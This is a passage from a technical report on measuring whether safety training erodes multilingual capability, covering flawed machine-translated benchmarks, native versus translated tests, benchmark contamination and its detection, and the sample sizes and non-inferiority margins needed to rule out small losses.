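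If severely flawed items could not register any loss, a 5-point loss would appear as 3.2 points on the worse version of ARC and 4.7 on the better one. These figures are rough because the raters knew which tests were machine-translated, and their agreement was weak on three of them, including the worse ARC. On HellaSwag they disagreed only about how bad the items were. Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure how the flaws affect comparisons between models.

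The other audit covers far more items but relies on software. It examines EU20, a set of five English benchmarks translated into 20 European languages with DeepL. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) first checked for missing text and found that 327 of HellaSwag's 10,042 items had empty answer options in at least one language. Three language models then marked the translation errors in each item, and an error counted if at least two models agreed on its type. The table gives the results. Accuracy errors are those that change what the text says, rather than its style.

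| Benchmark | Items judged free of errors | Items with an accuracy error, by language | Share of accuracy errors that impair the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 73% | 9–25% | 74% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 66% | 15–32% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65% | 15–30% | 75% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 57% | 17–35% | 83% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 19% | 74% in Latvian | 88% |

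Multiplying the last two columns suggests that between 12% and 26% of the exam questions, depending on the language, contain an error that impairs the meaning. If all of those were broken, a 5-point loss would appear as 3.7 to 4.4 points. The same calculation gives 65% for HellaSwag in Latvian, where the loss would appear as only 1.7 points. Language models may misjudge translations into languages they know poorly, and the only human check used human-edited versions of some exam questions. But the Icelandic experts also found HellaSwag by far the worst of the tests, which makes the ordering more credible.

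Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, trace many errors to translating a question and its answer options separately, so that the two no longer fit together. Grammar can also give the answer away. In an invented example, an English item reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too small", with "trophy" and "suitcase" as the options. In Spanish, "too small" becomes the feminine *demasiado pequeña*, and only the word for suitcase is feminine. The item can then be answered from grammar alone, so a model that had lost commonsense reasoning but could still use Spanish grammar would get it right.

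Global MMLU, the translated exam in the RefusEU study, has some of these problems. According to Yukhymenko and colleagues, Google Translate produced the first version in 42 languages, with questions and answers translated separately, and people corrected only about a fifth of the machine-translated text. But broken items can't explain the study's main result, that its smaller model lost only 0.31 points on average when trained in all 12 languages. If half of the questions were broken, more than the EU20 audit suggests, the loss on the sound ones would be 0.62 points. When the measured loss on exam questions is small, what the questions ask about and how the model has to answer them therefore matter more than whether some are broken.

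### Ranking different models

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of rankings. It scored 29 models, from 0.4 to 123 billion parameters, on seven native tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. Two of the tests, one in Estonian and one in Lithuanian, come from the same set, INCLUDE. The study paired each test with the English exam questions that DeepL had translated into the same language.

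The researchers first compared how the tests ranked the models. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two tests agree on the order of every pair of models and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs. The 29 models form 406 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means that two tests disagree on roughly 22 pairs, and a tau of 0.51 means that they disagree on about 100.

Strong models do well on nearly every test, so some agreement would appear even if the two tests had little in common. The researchers therefore also checked whether the translated exam adds anything to what simpler facts about a model already predict. They first predicted each native score from the model's size and its Belebele score in that language, and then added the translated exam score:

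$$\text{native} = a + b_1\log(\text{size}) + b_2\,\text{Belebele}\;[\,+\;b_3\,\text{translated exam}\,]$$

If the translated exam provides information of its own, the longer formula should explain more of the variation in native scores. The study calls this effect robust if it is statistically significant, remains clearly positive when the models are resampled at random, and holds when any one of the 17 model families is removed. It calls the effect marginal if it is significant but fails one of the other checks.

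| Native test | Items | Rank agreement (tau) | Variation explained without the translated exam | Added by the translated exam | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and medical exams | 545 | 0.89 | 85.6% | 12.8 points | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 1,614 | 0.88 | 95.4% | 2.4 | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 534 | 0.87 | 89.0% | 7.6 | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 3,600 | 0.85 | 93.4% | 4.1 | Robust |
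| Danish citizenship test | 668 | 0.82 | 95.1% | 0.9 | Marginal |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 224 | 0.72 | 81.8% | 5.9 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 1,292 | 0.51 | 35.3% | 3.5 | None found |

Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated test is a good substitute when it covers much the same material as the native one. Swedish and American exams cover similar chemistry and medicine, so the match is close in those subjects. A translated test can still be useful when the native one has local content. By the study's automatic labels, about 86% of the Norwegian quiz questions depend on culturally specific knowledge, yet the translated exam helped predict scores on the quiz.

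SwedishFacts, which asks about people and events in Sweden, is the exception. This may be because American exam questions reveal little about what a model knows of Sweden, or because SwedishFacts is the only one of the seven tests in which the model writes its answer instead of choosing from a list. The Danish citizenship test offers some support for the first explanation, because it is multiple choice, almost entirely local in content, and gained very little from the translated exam. But the study can't separate the two explanations. With only 29 models, it also can't rule out a link for SwedishFacts, and the researchers found weak signs of one when they took each model's English exam score into account.

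The table supports translated tests more than its last row suggests. Size and Belebele alone explain 82% to 95% of the variation in six of the seven native tests, and Belebele is a translated test.

Native tests have a clearer advantage when scores are compared with people's opinions of models. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* reports a correlation with local human judgements of 0.68 for localised tests and 0.47 for translated ones. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) describes a Korean study with a smaller gap, in which a native exam correlated at 0.94 with people's ranking of models and a translated one at 0.86.

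None of this shows whether a translated test can register a loss. If the same share of items is broken for every model, the differences between models' scores all shrink by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change. Given enough items, a test with 60% of them broken would still rank models correctly but would show only 40% of any loss, so a tau of 0.89 is compatible with severe shrinkage.

### What the questions are about

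A perfectly translated item can also miss a loss because it tests the wrong knowledge. Lillepalu and Alumäe report that when people labeled a sample of the original exam questions for Global MMLU, 28% required culturally sensitive knowledge, and 84.9% of the geography questions were about North America or Europe. A Yoruba version of such a test shows whether a model can still answer questions about American law in Yoruba, but reveals much less about whether it still knows how land inheritance works in Ibadan.

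This matters because further training can improve a model's knowledge of some topics while reducing its knowledge of others. For *BertaQA*, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2024) collected 4,756 trivia questions written in Basque, roughly half about the Basque Country and half about the wider world, and had professionals translate them into English. They then compared Llama 2 models with versions trained further on Basque text. After this training, the largest model's score on the English questions rose from 49.2% to 62.6% for Basque topics and fell from 77.7% to 73.6% for general ones. The smallest model gained 6 points on Basque topics and lost 11 on general ones.

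Testing only general knowledge would have suggested that the training did harm, and would have missed the gain on the other half, which was larger than the loss in two of the three models. Yet when Etxaniz and colleagues compared 20 models, scores on the two halves correlated at 0.84. Either half would therefore have ranked those models quite well, even though the halves showed opposite effects when used to measure what the training did to a single model.

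The Basque training was probably a much bigger intervention than safety training, and it added knowledge, so its results don't show that safety training in English erodes local knowledge. But if safety training did erode it, a test made of American exam questions would be a poor way to detect the loss.

### Tests of one model that has changed

A few studies have looked more directly at whether translated tests register a change in a model, although none of them is about safety training. Chen and colleagues come closest to the comparison needed to support a claim of no loss. They trained copies of eight base models to follow instructions in Spanish, Russian or Chinese. Some copies were trained on examples written by native speakers, and others on the same number of examples translated from English by Google Translate or the language model Command R. The researchers then checked which tests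 showed a difference between copies that differed only in their training examples.

The table gives the scores for one of the models, Qwen1.5-7B. In TyDi QA and XQuAD, the model answers questions about a passage. CMMLU is a Chinese counterpart of the English exam questions.

| Test | Origin | Native examples | Translated by Command R | Translated by Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA (Russian) | Native | 37.0 | 34.2 | 27.2 |
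| CMMLU (Chinese) | Native | 72.3 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| XQuAD | Translated by people | 34.9 | 24.9 | 22.0 |
| MGSM | Translated by people | 40.9 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| MMLU | Translated by machine | 50.2 | 49.6 | 49.8 |

The model trained on native examples scores higher on both native tests. The translated exam shows almost no difference, which is worrying because all three safety studies relied on this kind of test. But XQuAD is also translated, and it shows the biggest difference. In XQuAD the model has to write out an answer that matches the reference exactly, so the format seems to matter at least as much as the origin of the questions.

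Native examples may not improve a model's knowledge of physics or American history, in which case the translated exam correctly showed no change. The translated exam did register a difference in Chinese, where Llama 2 scored 34.4 after training on native examples and 27.6 or 30.4 after training on translated ones, a wider gap than on the native Chinese exam. Gemma, another of the models, scored slightly higher on the translated exam after training on translated examples. Native questions also didn't always reveal a larger difference. When GPT-4 rated longer answers to 50 translated questions, it strongly preferred those from models trained on native examples, but it showed no such strong preference on 50 native questions.

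In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) tested several multilingual models before and after compressing them. At the most aggressive setting for a 35-billion-parameter model, the average score outside English fell from 59.4 to 58.2 on machine-translated exam questions, and from 49.8 to 43.3 on MGSM, a set of arithmetic problems translated by people. Both tests registered a loss, but a developer who ran only the exam would have seen a drop about a fifth the size of the one in arithmetic.

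Marchisio and colleagues also showed people pairs of answers, one from the original model and one from a compressed version, and asked which was better. For the largest model, scores fell by an average of 1.7% in Japanese and 0.3% in French on the automatic tests, and by 16.0% and 16.6% in the human evaluation. The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because a slight but consistent flaw can change many preferences. The gap is more likely to exist because people read whole answers to open-ended requests, while most of the automatic tests score something narrower. Translation doesn't obviously explain it, since the prompts in the human evaluation also came from English.

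Some tests are too noisy or too hard to show whether a model is improving. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) screened 197 candidate tests for tracking small models during training in nine languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The 84 that passed had scores that rose steadily, varied little by chance, got clearly above guessing and ranked models consistently. The candidates included native tests as well as translated ones, and a test that is too hard for a small model early in training may work well for a finished one. But many models still score close to guessing in low-resource languages, and the same tests are likely to fail for them.

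A Hebrew study adds evidence that the same training can affect scores on translated and native tests differently. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) introduces a large native test of whether one sentence follows from another, and compares it with translated data for the same task. Training on native examples improved scores on the translated test only for some models and some kinds of example. Training on translated examples raised scores on the native test for the weaker models and lowered them for the strongest. If safety training had similarly uneven effects, a model's translated score might well move in the opposite direction from its native one.

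### When there is no native test

For most of the world's languages, the practical choice is a translated test or none. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) makes this point and proposes using a model's skill at translation as a first check on its wider ability in a language, saving more expensive tests for languages where that check finds problems. Machine translation can extend a test to almost any language. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* describes translating the data for four tasks into 198 languages, nearly as many as the 219 in the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues. The larger set revealed that existing multilingual tests make models look better at low-resource languages than they are, because of which languages the tests include.

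Translated tests can also detect large losses, as MGSM did when Qwen-2.5's Thai arithmetic collapsed. Machine translation can be good enough, at least in well-resourced languages. Chen and colleagues compared machine and professional translations of the exam questions in Spanish and Chinese. Each model's two scores differed by at most about a point, and both versions showed the same differences between models. That result may not hold for Khmer or Quechua, where machine translation is worse.

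A developer can also correct for the shrinkage with little work. Because both versions of the model answer the same items, native speakers can review a random sample to estimate *f*, and the developer can then divide the measured loss by 1 − *f*. It is better to review every item and drop the broken ones, which for MGSM means reading 250 short problems. Neither remedy adds questions about local life. For that, the Hebrew researchers suggest converting existing material in a language, such as question-answering and summarisation data, into new tests. They believe that many languages with modest resources have enough for this, but many of the least-resourced languages would have little to convert.

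## Whether contamination can hide a loss

Even a perfectly translated item is a poor test of ability if the model has memorised the answer. This can happen because developers train models on text from the web, where many benchmarks are posted with their answers. The model can then keep giving the right answer to an arithmetic problem after its arithmetic has become worse.

Suppose a model has memorised 50 of the 250 problems in a Swahili arithmetic test and can solve 60% of the other 200, so it gets 170 right. Safety training then lowers its success rate on the unfamiliar problems to 52%. It still gets the 50 memorised problems right but solves only 104 of the rest, for a total of 154. The score falls by 6.4 percentage points, although the true loss is 8. Memorised items shrink the measured loss here, just as broken ones do. But training could also help the model recall answers that it had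 seen but could not previously produce. If that happened for 16 of the problems it would otherwise have failed, the score would stay at 170, hiding the loss completely.

Contamination can also make a loss appear where there is none. If training doesn't affect the model's skill at arithmetic but makes it fail 16 of the 50 problems it had memorized, the score again falls by 6.4 points, and the developer would report a loss in arithmetic.

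Contamination can hide a larger loss where a model scores well, because more of its correct answers could have come from memory. Before its safety training, Qwen-2.5 solved 14% of the 250 Swahili problems in MGSM, so it could have answered at most 35 of them correctly from memory. This limit may not hold if the training brings back answers the model had seemed to forget.

### What later training does to remembered answers

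Nobody appears to have tested either possibility for safety training in any language. The closest experiments tested mathematics and programming in English, and together they found both effects.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pretraining of four small models on 25 billion tokens (short pieces of text). For one version of each model, they added five copies of each of two test sets to the first two billion tokens. One was GSM8K, the English arithmetic problems from which MGSM comes, and the other was a set of Python exercises. After this pretraining, the contaminated models scored about the same as the clean ones. The researchers then trained both versions further on uncontaminated problems of the same kinds, and the contaminated models scored higher, mostly by two to four points. After supervised fine-tuning, this advantage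 did not extend to similar problems that were not in the training data.

Memory adds almost nothing to the score before the later training but a few points to the score afterwards, which could hide a real loss of the same size. The evidence isn't strong for any single model, because the paper's formula gives an uncertainty of nearly four points either way for a test as long as GSM8K at 50% accuracy, but nearly all the gaps are in the same direction. The later training was also practice on the tested task, which probably made the old answers easier to retrieve. Safety training alone contains little arithmetic, so its effect may be weaker, though many developers teach refusals and mathematics in the same run.

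Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They pretrained very small models on text containing from zero to 3,162 copies of a competition mathematics test, then fine-tuned them on the separate practice problems that come with it. Fine-tuning made the correct test solutions more probable when the text contained fewer than ten copies of the test, but less probable when it contained more than ten. Yet on new problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning helped in 14 of 17 cases. The heavily contaminated models were mostly getting better at mathematics while forgetting the test, so anyone who looked only at the test would have concluded that fine-tuning had done harm.

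*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a hint of the same thing in a larger model. A round of reinforcement learning on clean data raised the average score of an uncontaminated Qwen model from 38.4% to 40.5%, but lowered that of a contaminated copy from 47.2% to 45.6%. The fall may be chance, because some of the six tests behind these averages are very short. The contaminated copy still led by five points, so it kept most of the advantage it had gained from contamination.

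Whether contamination hides a loss or imitates one may depend on the format of the test. Schaeffer and colleagues found that longer memorised solutions were more fragile, and that adding randomness to the model's choice of words cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. A model needs to remember only one letter to answer an exam question, but it has to write out a solution to an MGSM problem. Memorisation is therefore more likely to keep scores high on exam questions, and more likely to fail on MGSM, where the lower score would look like a loss. No one has tested this prediction directly.

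### How contamination crosses languages

A Hausa benchmark can be contaminated even if no Hausa version of it has ever been online. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed that memorised test answers carry over from one language to another. They translated three English tests into seven languages, trained two models to memorise one translated test at a time, and then tested them on the English originals. One model, LLaMA3-8B, scored 63.8% on the English exam questions before memorising a translation and between 65.3% (German) and 80.6% (Spanish) afterwards. On a mathematics test, its score rose from 42.0% to at least 81.7%, whichever translation it had memorised. Results on the school science test were mixed, and scores fell after training on the Chinese and Korean versions, perhaps because the translations were poor. Three existing methods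 for detecting contamination flagged only one of the 42 models that had memorised a translation.

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four models on English practice data mixed with Arabic translations of none, 10%, 50% or all of the test items. They then tested the models in English. The table gives the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

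| Model | No Arabic test items | 10% | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 58.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.3% | 56.0% | 56.2% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.2% | 38.1% | 38.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 22.0% | 24.4% | 26.1% | 28.4% |

Every model improved with every increase in the dose, but a larger dose also meant more training, so memorization may not account for the whole gain. Gemma started below the 25% expected from guessing and could have improved by learning the format. On a second test, in which the model finds answers in a passage, Mistral's score fell from 0.30 to 0.11 at the full dose, while the other three models improved. One of the two English-only detection methods did no better than chance on the exam questions at any dose, and the other gave a clear signal mainly for Llama.

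For low-resource languages, the worry is that a model that has seen an English test will also score higher on translations of it, since English tests are the most widely copied online. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite the experiment by Yao and colleagues as evidence of this, but it tested whether contamination passes from other languages to English, as did the Arabic study. Some support comes from Srivastava and colleagues (2025), who, as Abbas and colleagues describe, found that models can recall memorised English text when prompted in other languages, including lower-resource ones. The same seems likely to hold for exam answers, but how much this adds to a score in Hausa or Khmer is unknown.

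*When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing a hidden loss in many languages. The developers of one model it studied, Bloomz, had documented training it on FLORES-200, a translation test with the same sentences in some 200 languages. On that test, Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 out of 100 for overlap with the reference wording when translating into eight of the 15 languages tested, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. On two other collections of text, its translations from English into those three languages scored close to zero. Its FLORES scores came from memorised sentences in the target language, some of which it reproduced even when the source sentences were in Ewe or Maori, languages it had never trained on.

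Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on FLORES until it had memorised translations between English and ten other languages. They tested it on pairs it hadn't trained on, such as German to Tamil. Overlap with the reference translations rose for most of these pairs, by up to 16 points. But a second measure, which compares meaning instead of wording, fell for every pair except those with Maori or Xhosa as the target, where it was already very low. The researchers suspect that the memorised sentences raised the average overlap while the model's other translations got worse. The same extreme training caused both the memorising and the damage, so the experiment shows that a contaminated score can rise as quality falls, but not how often this happens in practice.

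### Two ways to look for contamination

Uppadhyay and colleagues reviewed 23 model releases and found that only three reported any test for contamination, all using methods designed for English. They therefore ran two tests of their own on seven open-weight models.

The first, STAMP, comes from *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025). Before releasing a benchmark, its makers have a language model paraphrase each item several times. Each paraphrase carries a watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words that readers don't notice. The makers publish one version and keep the others secret. Later, they measure the probability a suspect model assigns to each version. A model that never saw the benchmark should not consistently assign higher probability to the published wording, so a model that does this across hundreds of items has almost certainly trained on it.

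Uppadhyay and colleagues had to adapt this method because their benchmarks were already public. They used the existing items as the published version and had a large Qwen model write nine paraphrases of each. They flagged a model in a given language when the gap between originals and paraphrases was statistically significant.

The second test, the *Data Contamination Quiz* (DCQ; Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023), is a multiple-choice quiz for models whose internal probabilities are not available. Another model makes four decoys of a test item by replacing words with synonyms. The model being tested first takes a quiz containing only the decoys and a "none of these" option, to show which letters it tends to avoid. The original item then replaces the decoy at one of those letters, and the model must pick the exact wording from the named dataset. Guessing among the five options would be right 20%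 of the time, so a much higher success rate suggests that the model has seen the test items.

Uppadhyay and colleagues ran the quiz on 100 items per dataset and language. The table gives both sets of results, averaged over models and languages.

| Benchmark | Flagged by STAMP | Original recognised in the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (recognising paraphrases) | 67.9% (19 of 28) | 32.6% |
| MGSM (arithmetic) | 45.5% (35 of 77) | 30.9% |
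| AfriMGSM (arithmetic, African languages) | 21.0% (26 of 124) | 18.4% |
| MMMLU (exam questions) | 2.0% (2 of 98) | 19.6% |
| Global MMLU (exam questions) | 1.7% (5 of 292) | 17.5% |
| MILU (exams, Indian languages) | 0.0% (0 of 77) | 21.7% |

The two methods agree about PAWS-X and MGSM, which date from 2019 and 2022. The low figures are harder to trust. At the threshold the auditors used, a well-calibrated test would wrongly flag about 5% of clean cases, or around 15 for Global MMLU and four for MILU. The adapted test flagged five for Global MMLU and none for MILU. The cases are not independent, but the shortfall suggests that the test is biased towards finding benchmarks clean. This is possibly because models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text than to human writing, which would make human-written originals look less familiar than their paraphrases. Rastogi and colleagues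 warn against comparing human originals with machine paraphrases for this reason, and say that their method cannot be applied to text already published.

### Why a low reading is weak evidence in a low-resource language

Both tests depend on another model's command of the language. If Qwen writes poor Amharic, its paraphrases differ from the original in many ways, and this noise can hide the signal that STAMP is meant to detect. In the quiz, GPT-4.1's decoys changed 48.1% of the text in the English version of Global MMLU but only 5.8% in the Amharic version of AfriMGSM. In eight of the 85 combinations of dataset and language, the decoys were so close to the original that the quiz was nearly impossible, whatever the model had seen. Bad decoys can also make the quiz too easy, since a misspelt one is easy to reject. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), an earlier evaluation that used a version of the quiz, had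 already suggested that poor decoys might explain some of the differences between languages.

On AfriMGSM, the seven models recognised 45.7% of the English items and 15.3% of those in other languages. The African-language versions may have leaked less, but a quiz that works badly in those languages would produce the same pattern.

Quiz results also depend on the dataset name given to the model. Uppadhyay and colleagues gave models 100 of the English problems that AfriMGSM shares with MGSM, once under each name. Recognition changed by 9.7 points on average and by 23 for Gemma-3-12B. The problems were identical, so a ten-point difference between two benchmarks or languages may not be due to contamination at all.

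Finally, both tests check for familiarity with exact wording. A model that learned an answer in English might give it in Yoruba without having seen the Yoruba question, and neither test is designed to catch this. Later training can also make contamination harder to detect. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did this while leaving most of the inflated score in place.

### The most exposed tests, and what a fresh one would add

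Of the benchmarks behind the no-loss claims, MGSM has the strongest direct evidence of contamination. The audit flagged contamination in four of MGSM's 11 languages for Llama-3.1-8B and in four for Qwen3-4B, which are close relatives of two models in the self-distillation study. MGSM still showed the collapse in Thai arithmetic, so contamination hasn't made it useless for detecting large losses. But contamination does make a change of two or three points hard to interpret in either direction.

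The translated wording of MMMLU and Global MMLU shows little sign of leakage, but the English questions have been public since 2020. Models may have seen the questions in English, and these tests would probably miss that. A memorization effect much smaller than the one Kocyigit and Yildirim measured could hide or create a change of about 0.3 points, like the one in the RefusEU study. MILU is probably safer because it isn't a translation of a famous English test, but none of the claims described earlier are based on it. The audit did not test Belebele.

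A test written after the model's training data was collected would separate the two effects. The developer would run both the old test and the new one before and after safety training. If the score fell only on the new test, memorized answers were probably hiding a loss on the old one. If it fell only on the old test, that would point to lost recall. For arithmetic, the new test can simply be MGSM with different numbers. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed the numbers in their problems, the scores of even the most contaminated models they tried fell to about zero, the same as for clean models. A native speaker would still have to check every altered problem, because in many languages changing a number changes the form of the words around it.

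A new test is free of contamination only until someone posts it online. Its makers can keep it private, but then outsiders can't check the translations or the answer key, and the developer of a closed model could still keep any items that testers send it. Publishing one watermarked version, as Rastogi and colleagues propose, would at least make later leaks detectable. Their method worked reliably with about 600 items, more than twice as many as MGSM has in each language.

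## How small a loss the tests could detect

A test with accurate translations and no leaked answers can still miss a loss if it has too few questions. Suppose a model answers the same 250 Thai arithmetic problems before and after safety training. Afterwards it fails 12 problems that it used to solve and solves 8 that it used to fail, so its score falls by four problems, or 1.6 percentage points. The training may have done slight damage, or the 20 changes may have split 12 to 8 by chance, as 20 coin tosses often do.

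The other 230 problems don't help to decide between these explanations. Churn is the share of items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, here 20 out of 250, or 8%. The higher the churn, the more a score can move by chance. The typical size of these chance movements, the standard error, is roughly $\sqrt{\text{churn}/n}$ for a test with *n* items, or 1.8 points here.

A model's score can stay the same even when many of its answers change. Singh's *Certifying Compressed Language Models* includes 145 comparisons in which a compressed model scored exactly the same as the original, and in 128 of them the two differed on individual items. In the most extreme case, which used 198 geography questions, the compressed model got 17% wrong that the original had answered correctly, and another 17% right that the original had missed.

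### Margins and sample sizes

A non-inferiority test checks whether any loss is smaller than a margin declared beforehand. The testers add 1.645 standard errors to the measured loss, and the model passes if the total is below the margin. In the Thai example the total is 4.5 points, so the model would pass if the developer had declared a margin of five points, but not if it had declared three. The multiplier 1.645 is chosen so that a model whose true loss equals the margin would pass only 5% of the time.

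To plan a test, a developer needs to know how many items would give an undamaged model a good chance of passing:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^2 \times \text{churn}$$

Here *m* is the margin as a fraction, so two points is 0.02, and the 0.842 sets the chance of passing at 80%. At a churn of 0.14, which Singh found typical of compressed models on the English exam questions, a two-point margin needs 2,164 items. A one-point margin needs four times as many, 8,656, and a three-point margin needs 962. The formula doesn't include the difficulty of the questions. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, needs only 749 items at two points, because compression changed fewer of the models' results on it.

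All these figures are for training that caused no loss. If the true loss is one point, a developer with a two-point margin has only one point to spare and needs about 8,700 items for the same chance of passing.

An equivalence test is stricter because it must also rule out a gain larger than the margin. An unchanged model can then fail in either direction, so 1.282 replaces 0.842, as in the formula in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, and the requirement rises from 2,164 items to about 3,000. Singh's tables use 0.842 for equivalence tests too, but with 2,164 items an unchanged model would pass such a test only about 60% of the time. A claim of no loss needs only the one-sided test. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* explains that in medical trials this test needs fewer participants for the same power. Some researchers set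 a lower risk of error. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a machine-learning paper with a two-point margin fixed in advance, allows 2.5% instead of 5%, which would raise the one-sided requirement to about 2,750 items.

For most languages the number of items is already fixed, so it is more useful to solve the formula for the margin a test can support. The table gives this margin for some of the tests described earlier, using Singh's churn rates. A quarter of the compressed models exceeded the higher MGSM rate when tested on the English version of its problems.

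| Test | Items per language | Assumed churn | Smallest margin it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (arithmetic) | 250 | 0.077 | 4.4 points |
| MGSM, with higher churn | 250 | 0.198 | 7.0 |
| INCLUDE, Estonian (local exams) | 224 | 0.14 | 6.2 |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 534 | 0.14 | 4.0 |
| Estonian school exams | 1,614 | 0.14 | 2.3 |
| Translated exam questions, full set | about 14,000 | 0.14 | 0.8 |

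The full set of translated exam questions is easily large enough to rule out a two-point loss, but most of the native tests are much smaller. A developer who wanted to rule out a loss of that size in Estonian would have to combine several native tests.

These are planning figures, and a favorable result can rule out smaller losses than these. Qwen-2.5 had the same Thai arithmetic score before and after on-policy self-distillation. If churn was 7.7%, that result rules out a loss of more than 2.9 points at the usual 5% risk. Qin and colleagues don't report the churn, so a reader can't do this calculation with the real figure.

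The margin has to be set by judgment, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) advises tying it to something of practical importance instead of picking a round number. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed a difference of ten points between the languages, to match the width of its difficulty bands. All 12 models that could be assessed passed, although four had a detectable gap of up to 4.8 points. Ten points may be reasonable for checking that two sets of puzzles are about equally hard, but a developer who used that margin to test the effects of safety training could report no loss in Korean after a real loss of five points.

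### What the audit of compression claims found

Singh looked for declared margins in method papers, model cards and vendors' documents that describe a compressed model as equivalent to its original. He began with 17 claims and dropped one because the sentence he had recorded didn't appear in its source. He found no declared margin for any of the remaining 16. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave numbers that were results the developers had already measured.

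None of the 16 sources released item-by-item results for the tests behind its claim, so outsiders can't calculate the churn or run their own test. Five also reported too little for Singh to judge whether the evaluation was large enough. Of the other 11, ten had enough items for a two-point margin. The exception was the original paper on GPTQ, a popular compression method, which used 1,838 items, fewer than the 2,010 Singh estimated it needed. Those ten would still have enough items if he had used 1.282 instead of 0.842, since by his figures they could all detect differences of a point or less.

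The compression claims may therefore be right, and most of the developers who made them could have supported them by declaring a margin and publishing a small file. Medical researchers once had a similar habit. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* describes a review of 88 studies from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because an ordinary test had found no significant difference.

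Safety training is a parallel case because the developer also runs two versions of a model on the same items, hopes for a change near zero and reports only the totals. But a developer working in Khmer can't fix the problem just by reporting more, because the tests are too small.

The parallel is weaker for the churn rates. Singh's come from compressed models on English tests, and nobody seems to have published equivalent rates for safety training in a low-resource language. The true rates could well be higher. In a language a model handles poorly, its probabilities for competing answers are often close, so a small change in the weights can more easily change its answer. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared successive versions of models with seven or eight billion parameters, and found that 21% of items changed reliably after a minor update and 28% after a new generation. Those figures come from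 repeated answers to each question, so they aren't quite the same measure as Singh's, and a new generation involves far more than safety training. But if churn were 28%, the smallest margin MGSM's 250 problems could support would be 8.3 points.

Compression makes all of a model's weights less precise, whereas the losses from safety training may be concentrated in a few sensitive subjects. A model could then pass a test with a two-point margin even if most of the items it lost came from one of those subjects. Someone therefore has to read the items that changed to see whether the losses are concentrated.

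### Testing for a loss instead

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ask the opposite question in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, whether there is good evidence that a model got worse. Their test uses only the items whose answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the model is as good as before, each change is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the number of losses should follow the same pattern as heads in a series of coin tosses. In the Thai example, 12 of the 20 changes were losses. A fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 20 tosses 25% of the time, so this result is no real evidence of damage.

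The results on the same 250 problems therefore can't establish a loss or rule out one of three points. Such inconclusive results are usual. By Singh's figures, about 71% of his 1,707 comparisons showed neither a change nor equivalence within two points.

With enough items, the test can detect very small losses. Kübler and colleagues ran about 20,000 questions on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and detected a loss of 0.3 points after a form of compression. When they reran an unchanged smaller model, sometimes on different hardware or software, tiny rounding errors flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of items, and the score on one test moved by half a point. If a developer reports a loss of that size on a single test, rounding errors may be the cause.

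Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping items that are unlikely to flip. When they had a Llama model answer 12,032 difficult exam questions ten times with some randomness, its result never changed on 5,604 of them. Removing those would save nearly half the computation and keep most of the useful items. It wouldn't make a small test more sensitive, because the remaining items already provided the information. The same reasoning could also save native speakers a lot of work. In the Thai example, a reviewer who wants to know whether faulty items caused the measured loss has to read only the 20 problems whose result changed, preferably without knowing which version got them right.

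### What an average hides

Researchers who test many languages often report only the average score. If a model loses five points in one of ten languages and nothing in the others, the average falls by 0.5 points, which looks negligible.

Averaging over ten languages also makes the loss harder to detect, even though it uses ten times as many problems. Suppose each language has 250 problems and a churn of 7.7%. A one-sided test on the damaged language alone would detect the five-point loss about 89% of the time. The same test on the ten-language average would detect it about 23% of the time. Even that figure is optimistic, because it treats ten translations of the same problem as ten separate problems.

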